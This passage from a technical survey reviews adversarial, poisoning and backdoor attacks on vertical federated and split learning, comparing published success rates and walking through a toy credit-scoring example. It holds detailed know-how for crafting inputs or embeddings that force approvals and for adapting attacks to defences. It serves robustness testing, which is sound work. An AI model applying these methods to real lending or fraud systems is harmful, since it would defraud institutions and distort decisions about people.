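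With four passive parties, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on MNIST, 86% on FashionMNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CINIC-10, although results on the last two varied by more than 11 percentage points between runs. It reached 100% on the advertising dataset Criteo, but three older backdoor attacks scored at least 99.9% there, so that dataset hardly separates strong attacks from weak ones. On CIFAR-10, the attacker inferred only 21% of the labels correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack depends little on accurate labels. Alternatively, a strongly amplified embedding may make the top model predict some class almost regardless of the starting point. A tester can check this by repeating the attack with every class as the target.

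The active party in these experiments holds labels but no features, so when there is only one passive party, the attacker supplies the model's entire input. Its 100% success rate on MNIST and CINIC-10 in that case is unsurprising, and doesn't apply to a lender that also uses its own records.

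## How access, feature share and the place of the cut change success

The effect of reducing an attacker's access is easier to see within one study. Comparing success rates from different papers can't isolate it, because the papers also differ in datasets, perturbation budgets and measures of success. Pang and colleagues ran their search for dominating inputs at three levels of access, with the same datasets and the same limit on party A's changes.

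### Exact gradients, real records and made-up records

The whitebox and blackbox versions described earlier both use 20 of B's real records. In a harder blackbox version, A knows only the range of each of B's features, so it generates 20 records at random within those ranges. Each cell gives the share of A's inputs that the search turned into dominating ones, first by the 95% test and then by the 99% test.

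| Dataset | Whitebox | Blackbox, real records | Blackbox, made-up records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 42.8% / 22.0% | 40.0% / 32.8% | 14.9% / 11.3% |
| Credit | 87.6% / 52.6% | 54.1% / 41.1% | 54.0% / 41.2% |
| Vehicle | 87.9% / 74.8% | 87.1% / 60.0% | 57.2% / 56.2% |
| MNIST | 34.5% / 16.7% | 33.9% / 4.85% | 15.5% / 1.45% |
| VQA v2.0 | – / 14.2% | – / 10.9% | – / 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 43.8% | 69.3% / 52.2% |

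On MNIST, exact gradients barely raise the success rate under the 95% test, while real records more than double it. Under the 99% test, however, the whitebox attack succeeds over three times as often as the blackbox attack with real records. Hiding the gradients therefore gives some protection, which a tester would miss by looking only at the 95% figures.

On Credit, real records make no difference, but exact gradients add 33 percentage points by the 95% test. Pang and colleagues attribute the blackbox attack's lower rates to the difficulty of estimating gradients. That explanation fits Credit poorly, because the gradients of a logistic regression are easy to estimate. If each feature has its own limit, the best input depends only on the signs of A's weights, so a blackbox attacker that gets the signs right should find the same input as the whitebox attacker. Without the limit, the gap almost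 disappears (99.8% against 99.0%). The blackbox search may have changed the input too little. The attack's 54.1% rate is also barely above the 52.7% that random inputs reach on this dataset, although random inputs don't have to stay close to a real record.

Measuring success against a 95% threshold can exaggerate the effect of access. When A has to make up its records on MNIST, its success rate falls from 33.9% to 15.5%, but the average share of B's inputs for which its altered inputs fix the prediction falls only from 85.8% to 78.4%. Many altered inputs miss the threshold but keep most of their effect.

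Even if A makes up the records, it still needs help, because it has to see joint predictions for them and somebody presumably has to submit them to B. Pang and colleagues suggest that conspiring users could replace their own data or open new accounts, but acknowledge that B might notice if it examined its users' data closely. B would probably notice random numbers more easily than real records.

The limit on A's changes often affects success more than access does. Without a limit, the blackbox attack with real records succeeds 78.8% of the time on MNIST by the 95% test, more than twice the rate of the whitebox attack with a limit. The unlimited blackbox attack's success rate is also 2 to 11 percentage points higher on NUS-WIDE, Credit and Vehicle.

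### When less access does better

By the 99% test on NUS-WIDE, the blackbox attack succeeds 32.8% of the time and the whitebox attack only 22.0%. A whitebox attacker could also run the blackbox search, so the best whitebox attack must succeed at least as often as the blackbox one. The 22.0% therefore reflects the limits of the whitebox search used and understates the model's vulnerability.

Pang and colleagues explain that NUS-WIDE has many features with a complicated distribution, which makes the whitebox problem hard to solve. They add that the estimated gradients may be somewhat larger than the real ones, which would speed up the search. If so, a larger step size or more rounds should help the whitebox attack too. A tester who sees this reversal should retune the whitebox attack and start it from the inputs the blackbox attack found.

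Made-up records also beat real ones by the 99% test on VQA v2.0 and CIFAR-10, where they even beat exact gradients. On CIFAR-10, however, the average dominated share falls from 98.2% with real records to 80.9% with made-up ones. More searches fail badly with made-up records, but more of the others produce an input that fixes nearly every prediction. These random records may be more varied than real ones, which would make an input that fixes the prediction for all of them harder to find but give it more margin.

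The stopping rule makes all the blackbox rates somewhat optimistic. As printed, the search stops once A's input passes the chosen test on B's test data. A real attacker doesn't have that data and would need another way to decide when to stop.

### How many of B's records the search needs

Pang and colleagues varied the number of B's records on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gradient search succeeded more often with more records, but its running time grew in proportion to their number because it goes through every record in each round.

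A fuzzing tool, run for 12 hours each time, found the largest number of dominating inputs when it used about 15 to 20 records on MNIST and 20 to 50 on CIFAR-10. It found fewer with more records because it tests every altered input against all of them, and so gets through fewer inputs in the same time. A tester who can run the tool for longer can therefore use more records.

Small sets are enough because the changes for different records share a few directions. On MNIST, ten of those directions dominated close to 90% of B's inputs.

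### Moving features from one party to the other

Pang and colleagues also moved the line between the two parties' halves of the image and trained a new model for each division. The table shows how many unaltered inputs dominated by the 95% test. (The shares follow from the ratios in the paper.)

| A's share of the features | MNIST, A's inputs | MNIST, B's inputs | CIFAR-10, A's inputs | CIFAR-10, B's inputs |
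|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.00% | 94.30% | 0.00% | 47.6% |
| 39% | 0.00% | 20.49% | 0.30% | 31.0% |
| 50% | 0.87% | 0.43% | 2.63% | 7.20% |
| 57% | 5.79% | 0.00% | 13.9% | 2.10% |
| 64% | 50.40% | 0.00% | 31.3% | 0.10% |
| 68% | 72.40% | 0.00% | 36.2% | 0.10% |

When party A holds 19 of the 28 columns of each MNIST image (68%), nearly three-quarters of its unaltered inputs determine the joint model's prediction almost on their own. The model's accuracy does not reveal this, since it stays between 97.5% and 98.2% on MNIST and between 86.2% and 86.6% on CIFAR-10 however the parties divide the features.

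When A alters its inputs, its success rate approaches 100% once its share of the features passes 64% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Half of the unaltered MNIST inputs already dominate at that share, which accounts for much of the success rate there. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the success comes from the attack.

Pang and colleagues recommend giving the parties similar numbers of features. An even split keeps honest inputs from dominating by accident but gives little protection against an attacker, as the 98.9% result on CIFAR-10 shows.

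They attribute this to weights being about the same size for every feature, which gives a party with more features more total weight. When the weights differ, the number of features a party holds can be a poor guide to its influence. In the credit model, A needs to change each of its two features by 0.292 to get the applicant approved. If B gave A the feature with weight 1.0, A would hold three of the five features and need to change each by only 0.38 / 2.3 = 0.165. If B gave A the feature with weight −0.4 instead, A would still hold three features but need to change each by 0.38 / 1.7 = 0.224.

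### Adding parties

The dominating-input attack weakens when more parties share the features. These are Pang and colleagues' whitebox results by the 95% test, with one attacker:

| Parties | MNIST, limited changes | MNIST, no limit | CIFAR-10, limited changes | CIFAR-10, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.5% | 92.9% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 9.40% | 56.0% | 51.2% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 3.20% | 48.0% | 49.3% | 64.4% |

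Over the same range, the number of dominating inputs that the fuzzing tool found in 12 hours fell from 113 to 9 on MNIST and from 773 to 38 on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues attribute the decline to A's share of the features, which shrinks as parties join. On MNIST, A holds 14 columns with two parties, 11 with three and 8 with five.

Qiu and colleagues fixed the attacker's share of the features at 10% to isolate the effect of adding parties. With two parties, the label holder had the other 90%. Each new party then took 10% of the features from the label holder, until ten parties had equal shares. As parties were added, the attacks on BANK and CIFAR-10 got no weaker and sometimes got stronger. They suggest that the attacker gains influence when no other party holds most of the features.

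That can't be true of every model. In the credit model, splitting B's three features among three parties leaves the score unchanged, and A still has to change its features by 0.292. In a split network, though, each party's bottom model receives only that party's features. A bottom model given a tenth of a photograph probably produces a much less useful embedding than one given nine-tenths, so dividing the honest side's features among more parties can weaken that side.

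### More than one attacker

A second attacker helps only if it cooperates with the first. In Yao and colleagues' work, an attacker that controlled more channels succeeded more often because it optimised all the altered embeddings together. Pang and colleagues tested rival attackers, who each submitted a dominating input without coordinating.

With three parties, two of them attackers, one of the attackers dominated 98.67% of the results on MNIST and 96.45% on CIFAR-10. Party A, one of the two attackers, dominated only 45.87% and 65.61% of all results. With three honest parties and two attackers, the attackers' combined share fell to 93.48% and 90.38%, and A's own share was about 43% on both datasets. So an input that passes the 95% test, which assumes that all other parties submit ordinary data, may work less than half the time when another party is also attacking.

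### Attacking with a tenth of the features

Qiu and colleagues report an attack success rate of close to 90% on a two-class task for an attacker with only 10% of the features. This attacker has also poisoned the training, so the figure doesn't describe altered inputs alone. (The abstract gives the figure without naming the dataset. Elsewhere, the paper puts the poisoned attack on BANK at over 99% with the same share.)

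Their sweep over feature shares shows how more access, poisoning or feature share can compensate for less of another. The table gives results for the generation attack.

| What the attacker has | Two-class tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Posteriors, honest training | Nearly 99% with more than 30% of the features | Considerable success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 only above 50% |
| Posteriors, poisoned training | Over 99% on BANK with 10% | 85% on MNIST with 30% |
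| Labels for 1% of the training samples, no posteriors, poisoned training | Still effective with 30% | Still effective above 50% |

Poisoning seems to matter most when the attacker has few features. On two-class tasks, an attacker with more than 30% of the features hardly needs it. On MNIST, it lets an attacker succeed with a share that would otherwise be too small. But poisoning doesn't always make up for missing features. Qiu and colleagues say their attacks perform poorly on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the features, and on CIFAR-100 even the poisoned attacks weaken when the share is below 70%.

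Comparing the two poisoned settings shows what the posteriors contribute. Comparing the label-only attack with the honest-training attack would understate their value, because only the label-only attacker benefits from poisoning.

Qiu and colleagues' attacker writes its own embedding, which has 16 entries whether the attacker holds 10% or 90% of the features. A smaller share makes the top model rely less on those entries but doesn't reduce their number. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the attacker alters features, so a smaller share would leave it with both fewer values to change and less influence over the result.

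### Keeping more layers on the client

In a U-shaped split, the client can keep more of the network. Fan and colleagues tested whether this weakens SLADV, an attack in which the server trains shadow layers to replace the client's first layers, by increasing the client's first part from one layer to four. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, first with the server's shadow layers unchanged and then with a deeper set.

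| Client's first layers | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.84 / 27.84 | 29.86 / 29.86 | 35.22 / 35.22 | 34.77 / 34.77 |
| 2 | 23.68 / 23.94 | 25.74 / 26.19 | 34.98 / 35.10 | 32.77 / 32.99 |
| 3 | 18.55 / 20.48 | 21.79 / 22.90 | 32.11 / 33.76 | 28.56 / 30.20 |
| 4 | 13.59 / 17.68 | 15.89 / 18.56 | 27.47 / 30.30 | 24.35 / 27.62 |

When the client keeps four layers, the attack loses half its effect if the server uses images of house numbers (SVHN), but only about a fifth if it uses CIFAR-100. The choice of images therefore matters more as the client keeps more layers, which fits Fan and colleagues' view that deeper layers respond to more task-specific features. Testing with SVHN alone would overestimate the protection.

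Deeper shadow layers recover between a fifth and just over a third of what the server lost. To use them, the server has to guess how many layers the client has, since it can't see the client's model.

The exact position of these cuts is unclear. Fan and colleagues say the client's first part has two layers by default, but their results for the default setting reappear in the one-layer row. They may have counted layers differently in the two places, so a client shouldn't treat "four layers" as a precise recommendation.

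### Changing the architecture

The type of network affects the result about as much as the place of the cut does. Averaged over the four image sources, SLADV lowers accuracy by 27.4 points on EfficientNet, 31.9 on ResNet, 38.5 on DenseNet and 39.0 on MobileNet. Fan and colleagues suggest that MobileNet loses more accuracy because its lighter design learns fewer useful features, and that DenseNet does because its many skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to later layers, also carry errors towards the end of the network.

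They also note that the same two architectures were more vulnerable to the older transfer attacks VR and SSA. This suggests that some networks are easier to fool regardless of which party holds which layers. The ranking could also partly reflect how sensitive each network is to random noise of the same size.

### Separating the causes

The comparison of attackers with different access is the easiest to interpret, because a tester can train one model and change only the attacker. Small differences could still be sampling error. If each MNIST rate came from 1,000 attacked inputs, the 0.6-point gap between 34.5% and 33.9% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. With that many inputs, the NUS-WIDE reversal of almost 11 points would be far too large to be sampling error.

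For the other comparisons, the parties must train a new model for each setting, so some of the difference in success may come from the training run. They could estimate how much by training several models with the same division of features but different random starting weights. They could also separate the effect of feature share from that of the number of parties on MNIST by training two models in which A holds 11 columns. One other party would hold the remaining 17 columns in the first model, and two parties would divide them in the second.

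Moving the cut in SLADV affects how hard the client's layers are to imitate, but a deeper client also has more layers that the server can change through the altered gradients it returns. Fan and colleagues used altered gradients at every depth they tested. Repeating the test with unaltered gradients would show whether keeping more layers on the client also helps against a server that only observes training.

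The effect of access may also depend on feature share. Pang and colleagues compared levels of access mostly at an even split, so we can't tell from their results whether losing exact gradients would reduce attack success more or less for a party with 20% of the features than for one with half. A tester can find out by training one model with an even split and one with the real split, then running the whitebox and blackbox attacks on both.

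## Tabular, image, text and graph data

A perturbation is valid if the altered input could have come from a real record. Most of the attacks in earlier sections limit only the size of each change. A size limit suits pixels, but in tabular data it still allows impossible values, such as one and a half loans. How much the need for validity restricts an attacker depends on the type of data and on whether anyone outside the attacking party can see the input.

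### What counts as a valid change

| Data | What the values are | What a valid change must respect | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Pixels with 256 levels of brightness | Whole levels between 0 and 255 | Largest change to any pixel, judged by eye |
| Tables | Amounts, whole numbers and categories | Each column's range and type, links between columns, and facts in outside records | Largest change to a column, or number of columns changed |
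| Text | Words from a fixed vocabulary | Grammar and the original meaning | Number of words changed |
| Graphs | Links (edges) that either exist or don't | Which links are possible between two nodes | Number of edges added or removed |

Keeping a perturbed image valid barely constrains an attacker. A gradient step may produce a brightness of 130.4, which must be rounded to a whole number, but rounding changes it by at most half a level, a sixteenth of the customary budget of 8 levels.

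A language model turns each word into a vector of numbers, and the gradient gives a direction in which to move that vector. A small step away from "poor" ends at a point that matches no word, and the nearest real word is usually still "poor", so converting the vector back to text can undo the attack. Text attacks therefore try real replacement words and keep the one that most raises the target class's score. Graph attacks face a similar problem because an edge is either present or absent, so they use the gradient to rank possible edges, then add or remove the highest-ranked one.

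Tables combine continuous and categorical values in a single row. An income can change by one euro, but an occupation can only be replaced with a different one.

### A credit record that breaks the rules

Suppose a card company is party A, and one of its customers has a joint score of −0.38, so the lender rejects the application. The company scales each column to run from 0 to 1 before applying the weights below, so FGSM with a budget of 0.15 moves every column by 15% of its range.

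| Column | Range | Weight | Original | After the gradient step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loans | 0 to 10 | −0.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Salaried | 0 or 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Self-employed | 0 or 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Age of account | 0 to 20 years | 0.4 | 4 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| Card balance | €0 to €4,000 | −0.2 | €1,200 | €600 | €900 |
| Share of €2,000 limit used | 0 to 100% | −0.6 | 60% | 45% | 45% |
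| Joint score | | | −0.38 | 0.04 | −0.195 |

The gradient step changes the model's decision so that the customer gets the loan, but the resulting row of data is impossible. It lists 1.5 loans and an employment status that is 15% salaried. The account age is three years greater than the opening date allows, and the €600 balance is listed as 45% of the credit limit when it should be 30%.

Projection replaces the row with a valid one inside the same budget. The number of loans has to be 2, because changing it to 1 would move it by 20% of its range. The occupation and the age of the account return to their original values. The balance becomes €900, the lowest amount that keeps the share of the limit within the budget. The score is now −0.195, and the lender rejects the customer again. The gradient step had added 0.42 to the score, but the valid row adds only 0.185, the most that any valid row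 within this budget can add.

The L-infinity limit doesn't suit the occupation columns. Switching the customer from self-employed to salaried changes both columns by 1 and adds 0.8 to the score, more than enough for approval. Any limit below 1 rules out the switch, while a limit of 1 lets every other column take any value. A tester should give categories a separate limit, such as one changed category per record.

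Projecting after every step can also stall the search. If PGD used steps of 0.04, the first step would lower the number of loans from 3 to 2.6, and rounding would restore it to 3. The same would happen at every later step. The attacker can avoid this by keeping the unrounded values for the next step and using the rounded row only to check whether the attack has succeeded.

### Who has to obey the rules

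These limits apply to a customer who fills in a form or an intruder whose edits pass through a database that checks them, but not to the card company itself, which can feed 1.5 loans into its bottom model without the lender seeing the row. Some rules involve data from both parties. If A holds the years a person has worked and B holds the person's age, neither can check one against the other without an extra protocol.

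An attacker who alters the embedding directly doesn't need a row of data that produces the change. The card company, for example, can add 0.38 to the number it sends. This works even when the embedding is computed from discrete features such as words or edges. The only remaining limit is any check the receiver runs on the vector, unless the parties round or hash their embeddings, which makes the entries discrete too.

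Most published targeted attacks on VFL submit an embedding that the attacker has built or copied. Three of the four earlier attacks that Tan and colleagues list do this, and only Pang and colleagues' attack optimises the input. Yao and colleagues' attack on film reviews also changes embeddings, so it never has to find a replacement word. Its success rate therefore doesn't measure what a reviewer could achieve by rewording a review.

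In Liu and colleagues' attack on models that classify the nodes of a graph, the attacker changes the embeddings it uploads. The attack succeeded 81% to 86% of the time on three datasets, at least 21.8 percentage points more often than three attacks that change the graph. The comparison is rough because part of the gap may come from the attack's better surrogate model, and a limit on changes to embeddings has no exact equivalent for edges. The attack's success depended little on how much data the attacker held. With 32 honest passive parties, the attacker had only 1.51% of the node attributes and edges but still succeeded 75% of the time. By contrast, Pang and colleagues' attack on input features weakened sharply as more parties joined.

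### A label-only attack on tables

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, attack tabular models using only predicted labels, and keep the altered rows valid. Their rules cover ranges, whole numbers, categories and business rules. The attack works in four stages:

1. It ranks the columns with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature's value contributed to a prediction.
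2. It makes random changes, mostly to the highest-ranked columns, and enlarges them until the label flips.
3. It repeatedly tests a point between the last row with the old label and the first row with the new one, which brings it close to the decision boundary.
4. It moves the columns back towards their original values one at a time, and accepts each move only if the new label remains.

The experiments covered eight models on five public datasets, with a step size of 0.1 and at most 10 iterations. On three of the datasets (Titanic passengers, a balance scale and noughts and crosses), the attack succeeded on every record for every model. On the other two, forest cover and credit card approval, its success rate was between 95% and 100%.

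These rates are weaker evidence about robustness than they seem, because Stage 2 keeps enlarging the changes until the label flips, and the main results don't give the size of the final changes. An attacker who controls every column and has no firm limit on the size of the changes can always turn a rejected applicant into a copy of an approved one. One of the eight models was also poor before the attack. RoBERTa, a language model used without further training, classified only about 30% of Titanic passengers correctly, so reversing its predictions would have given about 70%.

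The number of queries is also unclear. Kazoom and colleagues report averages of about 3 to 10 iterations per record and say the attack needs few queries. But SHAP runs a model on many altered rows and normally uses the model's scores. An attacker who sees only labels would need many more queries to rank the features, or would have to get the ranking from a surrogate model.

None of these models is split between parties. In VFL, party A could run the same search on its own columns, but B's columns would stay fixed, so A could no longer copy an approved applicant's whole record. For some records, no valid change to A's columns would flip the label. Each test would also need a joint prediction for a record that both parties hold.

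The SHAP ranking can mislead an attacker with few columns. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the original credit model, with features spread evenly between 0 and 1, A's first feature equals its average of 0.5, so its SHAP value is zero even though its weight of 0.8 is the larger of A's two. The attack chooses columns in proportion to their SHAP values, so it would change only the second feature. Lowering that feature from 0.6 to 0 adds 0.30 to the score, less than the required 0.38. The attack would fail, although A could get the applicant approved by moving both features by 0.292.

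### Decision trees divided between parties

Many VFL systems for tabular data use decision trees instead of neural networks. A common choice is gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, and XGBoost is a popular implementation. Each branching point in a tree compares one feature with a threshold and belongs to the party that holds the feature. To choose the thresholds, either the active party sends protected label information to the passive parties, or the passive parties send it protected information about their features. At prediction time, a record starts at the top of each tree, and the owner of each branching point it reaches reports whether the record goes left or right. Here, A sends left-or-right answers instead of an embedding.

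*When adversarial example attacks meet vertical federated learning* compares model types in simulations and finds that federated models are more robust than non-federated ones. Within VFL, it finds that decision trees and XGBoost are much more robust than logistic regression and neural networks. Both findings depend on the attack, dataset and perturbation budget, which the abstract does not specify.

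Dividing a model doesn't by itself make it more robust. Logistic regression has the same formula in VFL as on a single computer, and training on the same data should give nearly the same weights. An attack on the credit model needs a change of 0.292 per feature if the attacker alters only A's two features and 0.115 if the attacker alters all five, although the model is the same. A fair comparison of the undivided and federated models therefore lets the attacker alter the same features in both. If the attacker can alter every feature of the undivided model but only one party's features in VFL, the federated model will look more robust because the attacker controls less of the input.

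The measured robustness of a tree depends on whether the attack uses gradients. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose B lends whenever A's first feature is at least 0.55, and our applicant has 0.5. FGSM leaves the row unchanged at any budget, but adding 0.05 is enough for approval, about a sixth of the change the linear model requires. Testing only with gradient attacks would therefore make the tree seem more robust than the linear model, although it is more fragile.

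Kazoom and colleagues avoid this problem because their attack uses no gradient of the model. These are their results for credit card approval:

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 76.94% | 95.73% |
| Random forest | 80.92% | 95.92% |
| XGBoost | 80.29% | 95.84% |
| CatBoost (another boosting method) | 82.05% | 96.05% |
| Logistic regression | 74.81% | 97.43% |
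| TabPFN (a neural network for tables) | 78.36% | 96.84% |

Kazoom and colleagues' attack succeeds almost as often on trees as on logistic regression, with a gap of less than 2 percentage points. An older blackbox attack by Agarwal and Ratha, which they cite for comparison, succeeded 32% of the time on a decision tree and 60% on logistic regression. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the model types are equally robust, since success rates near 100% leave little room for a difference and the two studies trained their own models. But it suggests that a claim about trees needs an attack designed for them, with a firm budget.

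A tester can sometimes determine exactly what A can achieve by altering its features. If A has two features, each with 9 thresholds across all the trees, then each feature has 10 intervals, and all values within an interval give the same result at every split. Testing one row from each of the 100 combinations therefore covers every possible alteration. With dozens of features there are too many combinations to test, though a perturbation budget rules out most of them.

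A dishonest party can go further by lying about the direction a row takes in a tree. It can report that a feature is above 0.7 in one tree and below 0.3 in another, although no real row could produce both answers. This is equivalent to writing an embedding directly, and a test that alters only features would miss it.

### Graph-Fraudster

In graph-based VFL, the parties hold different links and features of the same nodes, such as the payments between the same customers at two banks. The bottom model is a graph neural network, which computes a node's embedding by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. *Graph-Fraudster* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed what it describes as the first adversarial attack on such a system. The paper suggests that a customer might add transactions to look creditworthy, or a dishonest lending platform might alter its records on the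 customer's behalf.

The attacker knows the architecture of the top model and receives probabilities, but not gradients or weights. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. A small network generates made-up embeddings for the other parties. The attacker trains it until the top model returns the same probabilities for these embeddings as it did for the real ones.
2. The attacker trains a shadow model, a surrogate for the top model, on the made-up embeddings and the real probabilities.
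3. It applies FGSM to the shadow model to find out how the target node's embedding should change.
4. It computes how each possible edge in its own graph would move the node's real embedding towards that goal, then adds or removes the most useful edge.

The last step projects a continuous change onto a valid discrete one, as in the credit example, but measures distance between embeddings instead of rows.

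The printed rule for choosing an edge works only when adding edges. It selects the pair of nodes for which a larger edge value would bring the embedding closer to the goal. If the two nodes are already connected, the algorithm removes their edge, which moves the embedding away from the goal. A tester who repeats the attack should reverse the sign for existing edges.

Chen and colleagues let the attacker change one edge per target node and tested on five benchmarks. Four are citation networks of scientific papers, and the fifth, Pol.Blogs, contains links between political blogs. Two parties each held half of the edges and features. The table gives the joint model's accuracy when both bottom models are graph convolutional networks, a standard type of graph neural network. In the "random edge" baseline, the attacker links the target to a random node with a different predicted label.

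| Dataset | Classes | Average neighbours in one party's half | No attack | Random edge | Graph-Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 2.0 | 71.9% | 66.3% | 43.5% |
| Cora_ML | 7 | 2.8 | 80.9% | 76.6% | 48.0% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 1.4 | 62.9% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 2.2 | 71.8% | 64.5% | 34.4% |
| Pol.Blogs | 2 | 13.7 | 92.3% | 83.5% | 71.3% |

Graph-Fraudster lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points more than the better of two older attacks, NETTACK and FGA, which used surrogate models trained on the attacker's own data and the returned probabilities. A bottom model designed to absorb adversarial changes made little difference; accuracy on Cora fell to 45.4% instead of 43.5%.

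Even a budget of one edge allows a large change to a node with two neighbours. If a layer takes a plain average of a node and its neighbours, a third neighbour makes up a quarter of the result, whereas a new neighbour for a node that already has 14 makes up only a sixteenth. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the smaller drop on Pol.Blogs to its many links. On that dataset, a random edge causes 8.8 points of the 21-point drop, so the shadow model contributes less than the headline result suggests.

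The first step needs more access than the threat model allows. To train the generator, the attacker must backpropagate errors through the top model, which requires gradients it is assumed not to see. Liu and colleagues also list gradient feedback among the attack's requirements. Estimating the gradients by finite differences would take 32 predictions per node for an embedding of 16 entries, or about 87,000 for one training step over Cora's 2,708 nodes. The attacker would also have to submit made-up embeddings in the other party's place, which a passive party normally can't do.

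### NA2 and how it counts queries

*Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Against Vertical Federated Graph Learning* introduces NA2, an attack that needs far fewer queries. The malicious party first alters its own training data so that the joint model relies on it more. It then trains a shadow model on the altered data and the probabilities returned by the server, and uses this model to run attacks designed for graphs that are not split between parties. On five benchmarks, NA2 made those attacks more successful with only a few queries.

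"Query" has a different meaning here than in the earlier sections. NA2 counts each request as one query, and one request returns probabilities for many nodes. If a request covered a graph of 2,700 nodes, a tester who counts joint predictions would record 2,700 queries. A limit on predictions would therefore catch an attack that a limit on requests might miss.

Like other attacks that tamper with training, NA2 doesn't show how much the altered edges achieve by themselves.

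Liu and colleagues tested both attacks with less access. They replaced Graph-Fraudster's queries with a surrogate trained on graphs from another source, and gave NA2 those graphs instead of labelled training data. Targeted success fell to 33–46% for Graph-Fraudster and 37–48% for NA2. The surrogates' predictions matched the real top model's on only 25–35% of nodes. The lower success rates are consistent with the original results and show how much both attacks depend on information about the target model.

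### Separating the data from the rest of the experiment

Published comparisons between tables, images, text and graphs usually change several things at once. For example, Pol.Blogs has the most links per node, but it also has the fewest classes and no node features. An experiment could test whether the links explain its resistance to attack by removing them at random until each node has about two neighbours per party, then training a new model.

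With two balanced classes, even an ineffective targeted attack scores about 50%. This helps explain why so many attacks look strong on credit and advertising tables, which often have two classes, and why a quarter of the unaltered inputs in Pang and colleagues' Credit dataset already dominate. Training an image model on only two of its ten classes, while keeping the type of data and the split the same, would show how much of the gap between tabular and image results the number of classes explains.

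An L-infinity budget applies to every feature separately, so its effect can grow with the number of features. Half of an MNIST image has 392 pixels, while half of a 20-column table has 10 features. If all the weights were the same size, the same ε would move the image model's score about 39 times as far. The real difference is usually smaller, because models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights.

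How the parties divide the data affects results even without an attack. On Cora, an undivided model is 80.6% accurate, and splitting the edges and features lowers this to 71.9%. With images, a tester could measure the effect of each party seeing only half of an object by giving A every second column of pixels instead of the left half. A would hold the same number of features, but both parties would see the whole object in less detail.

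Some differences remain when these factors are equal. Tan and colleagues stored images of digits and clothing as tables. Both datasets have ten classes and images of the same size, but the same attack succeeded 39% of the time on digits and 90% on clothing. Most of that gap must come from the content of the data or the model trained on it. Labels such as "tabular" or "image" are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack will work on a new system.

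## Testing whether a defence works

A defence can stop a known attack without making the model much safer, because the attacker can respond to it. Suppose B, the lender in the credit model, starts to reject every application where A sends a number above 0.70. An attacker who always submits the features (1, 0), and so sends 0.80, now fails every time. But A can send 0.70 instead, which leads to approval for 95.6% of B's possible inputs, compared with 98.1% at 0.80 before the check. A tester who reran only the old attack would see its success rate fall to zero and miss this. The check also rejects the 1.25% of A's honest inputs that produce a number above 0.70.

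An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. How to adapt the attack depends on whether the defence changes the model's weights, the embeddings that reach the top model, or the evidence a party must give about its own computation.

### Retraining the model

Pang and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which the model also trains on altered inputs, left dominating inputs about as common as before. On the Credit dataset, their search turned 87.6% of A's inputs into dominating ones before this training and 96.0% after it, by the 95% test. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that retraining helped the attacker, because a quarter of the unaltered inputs already dominated before retraining and that share may have changed. A tester should therefore measure it again on the retrained model.

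Fine-tuning, which briefly continues the training of a finished model, looked more successful. After Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on dominating inputs they had already found, 64.2% of those inputs on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10 no longer dominated. But they tested only those inputs, and the same search might find others that still dominate, so these figures don't show how well the model resists a new attack.

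Retraining can also work by making the model rely less on A. If B's top model gave A's number half its present weight, A's best valid input would lead to approval for 78.1% of B's inputs instead of 98.1%. Real differences between applicants in A's data would also count half as much, so the model might become less accurate.

*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used two datasets to test adversarial training and several other defences against a party that can send any embedding. NUS-WIDE has five labels for web images, with the features divided between four parties. ExtraSensory has ten parties, each with readings from a different group of phone and watch sensors, and the model predicts whether the user is sitting. In each test, the last party used PGD with exact gradients and no limit on the size of the change. The table gives the model's accuracy. The figures without an attack come from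 the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*.

| Defence | How it works | NUS-WIDE, attacked | ExtraSensory, attacked | ExtraSensory, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.5% | 40.4% | 83.5% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on altered embeddings | 8.0% | 19.8% | 84.9% |
| Block-wise adversarial training | Alters one random party's embedding per sample | 7.3% | 0.0% | 80.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | Takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies | 41.8% | 42.4% | 83.6% |
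| Randomised ablation | Takes a vote over random groups of parties | 65.3% | 59.6% | 82.2% |
| Manifold projection | Passes the embeddings through a network trained on honest ones | 81.3% | 53.6% | 86.2% |
| CoPur | Looks for honest embeddings that match most parties | 83.7% | 79.0% | 85.7% |

Adversarial training barely helped on NUS-WIDE and may have weakened the model on ExtraSensory, although the results there varied widely. It struggles against unlimited changes because, in an additive model for example, a large enough number from A gets the applicant approved as long as B gives that number any positive weight.

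Adversarial training looks better against a cruder attack, in which the dishonest party flips the sign of its embedding and multiplies it by 10. It raised accuracy on ExtraSensory under this attack from 69.6% to 78.9%, so someone who had tested no other attack might have recommended it.

### Detecting altered embeddings

Pang and colleagues also tried to detect dominating inputs by clustering embeddings, with an accuracy of about 57% to 89%. Clustering only sorts embeddings into groups, so the defender needs some examples of known origin to tell which group came from dominating inputs, and has to assume that later attacks will resemble those examples.

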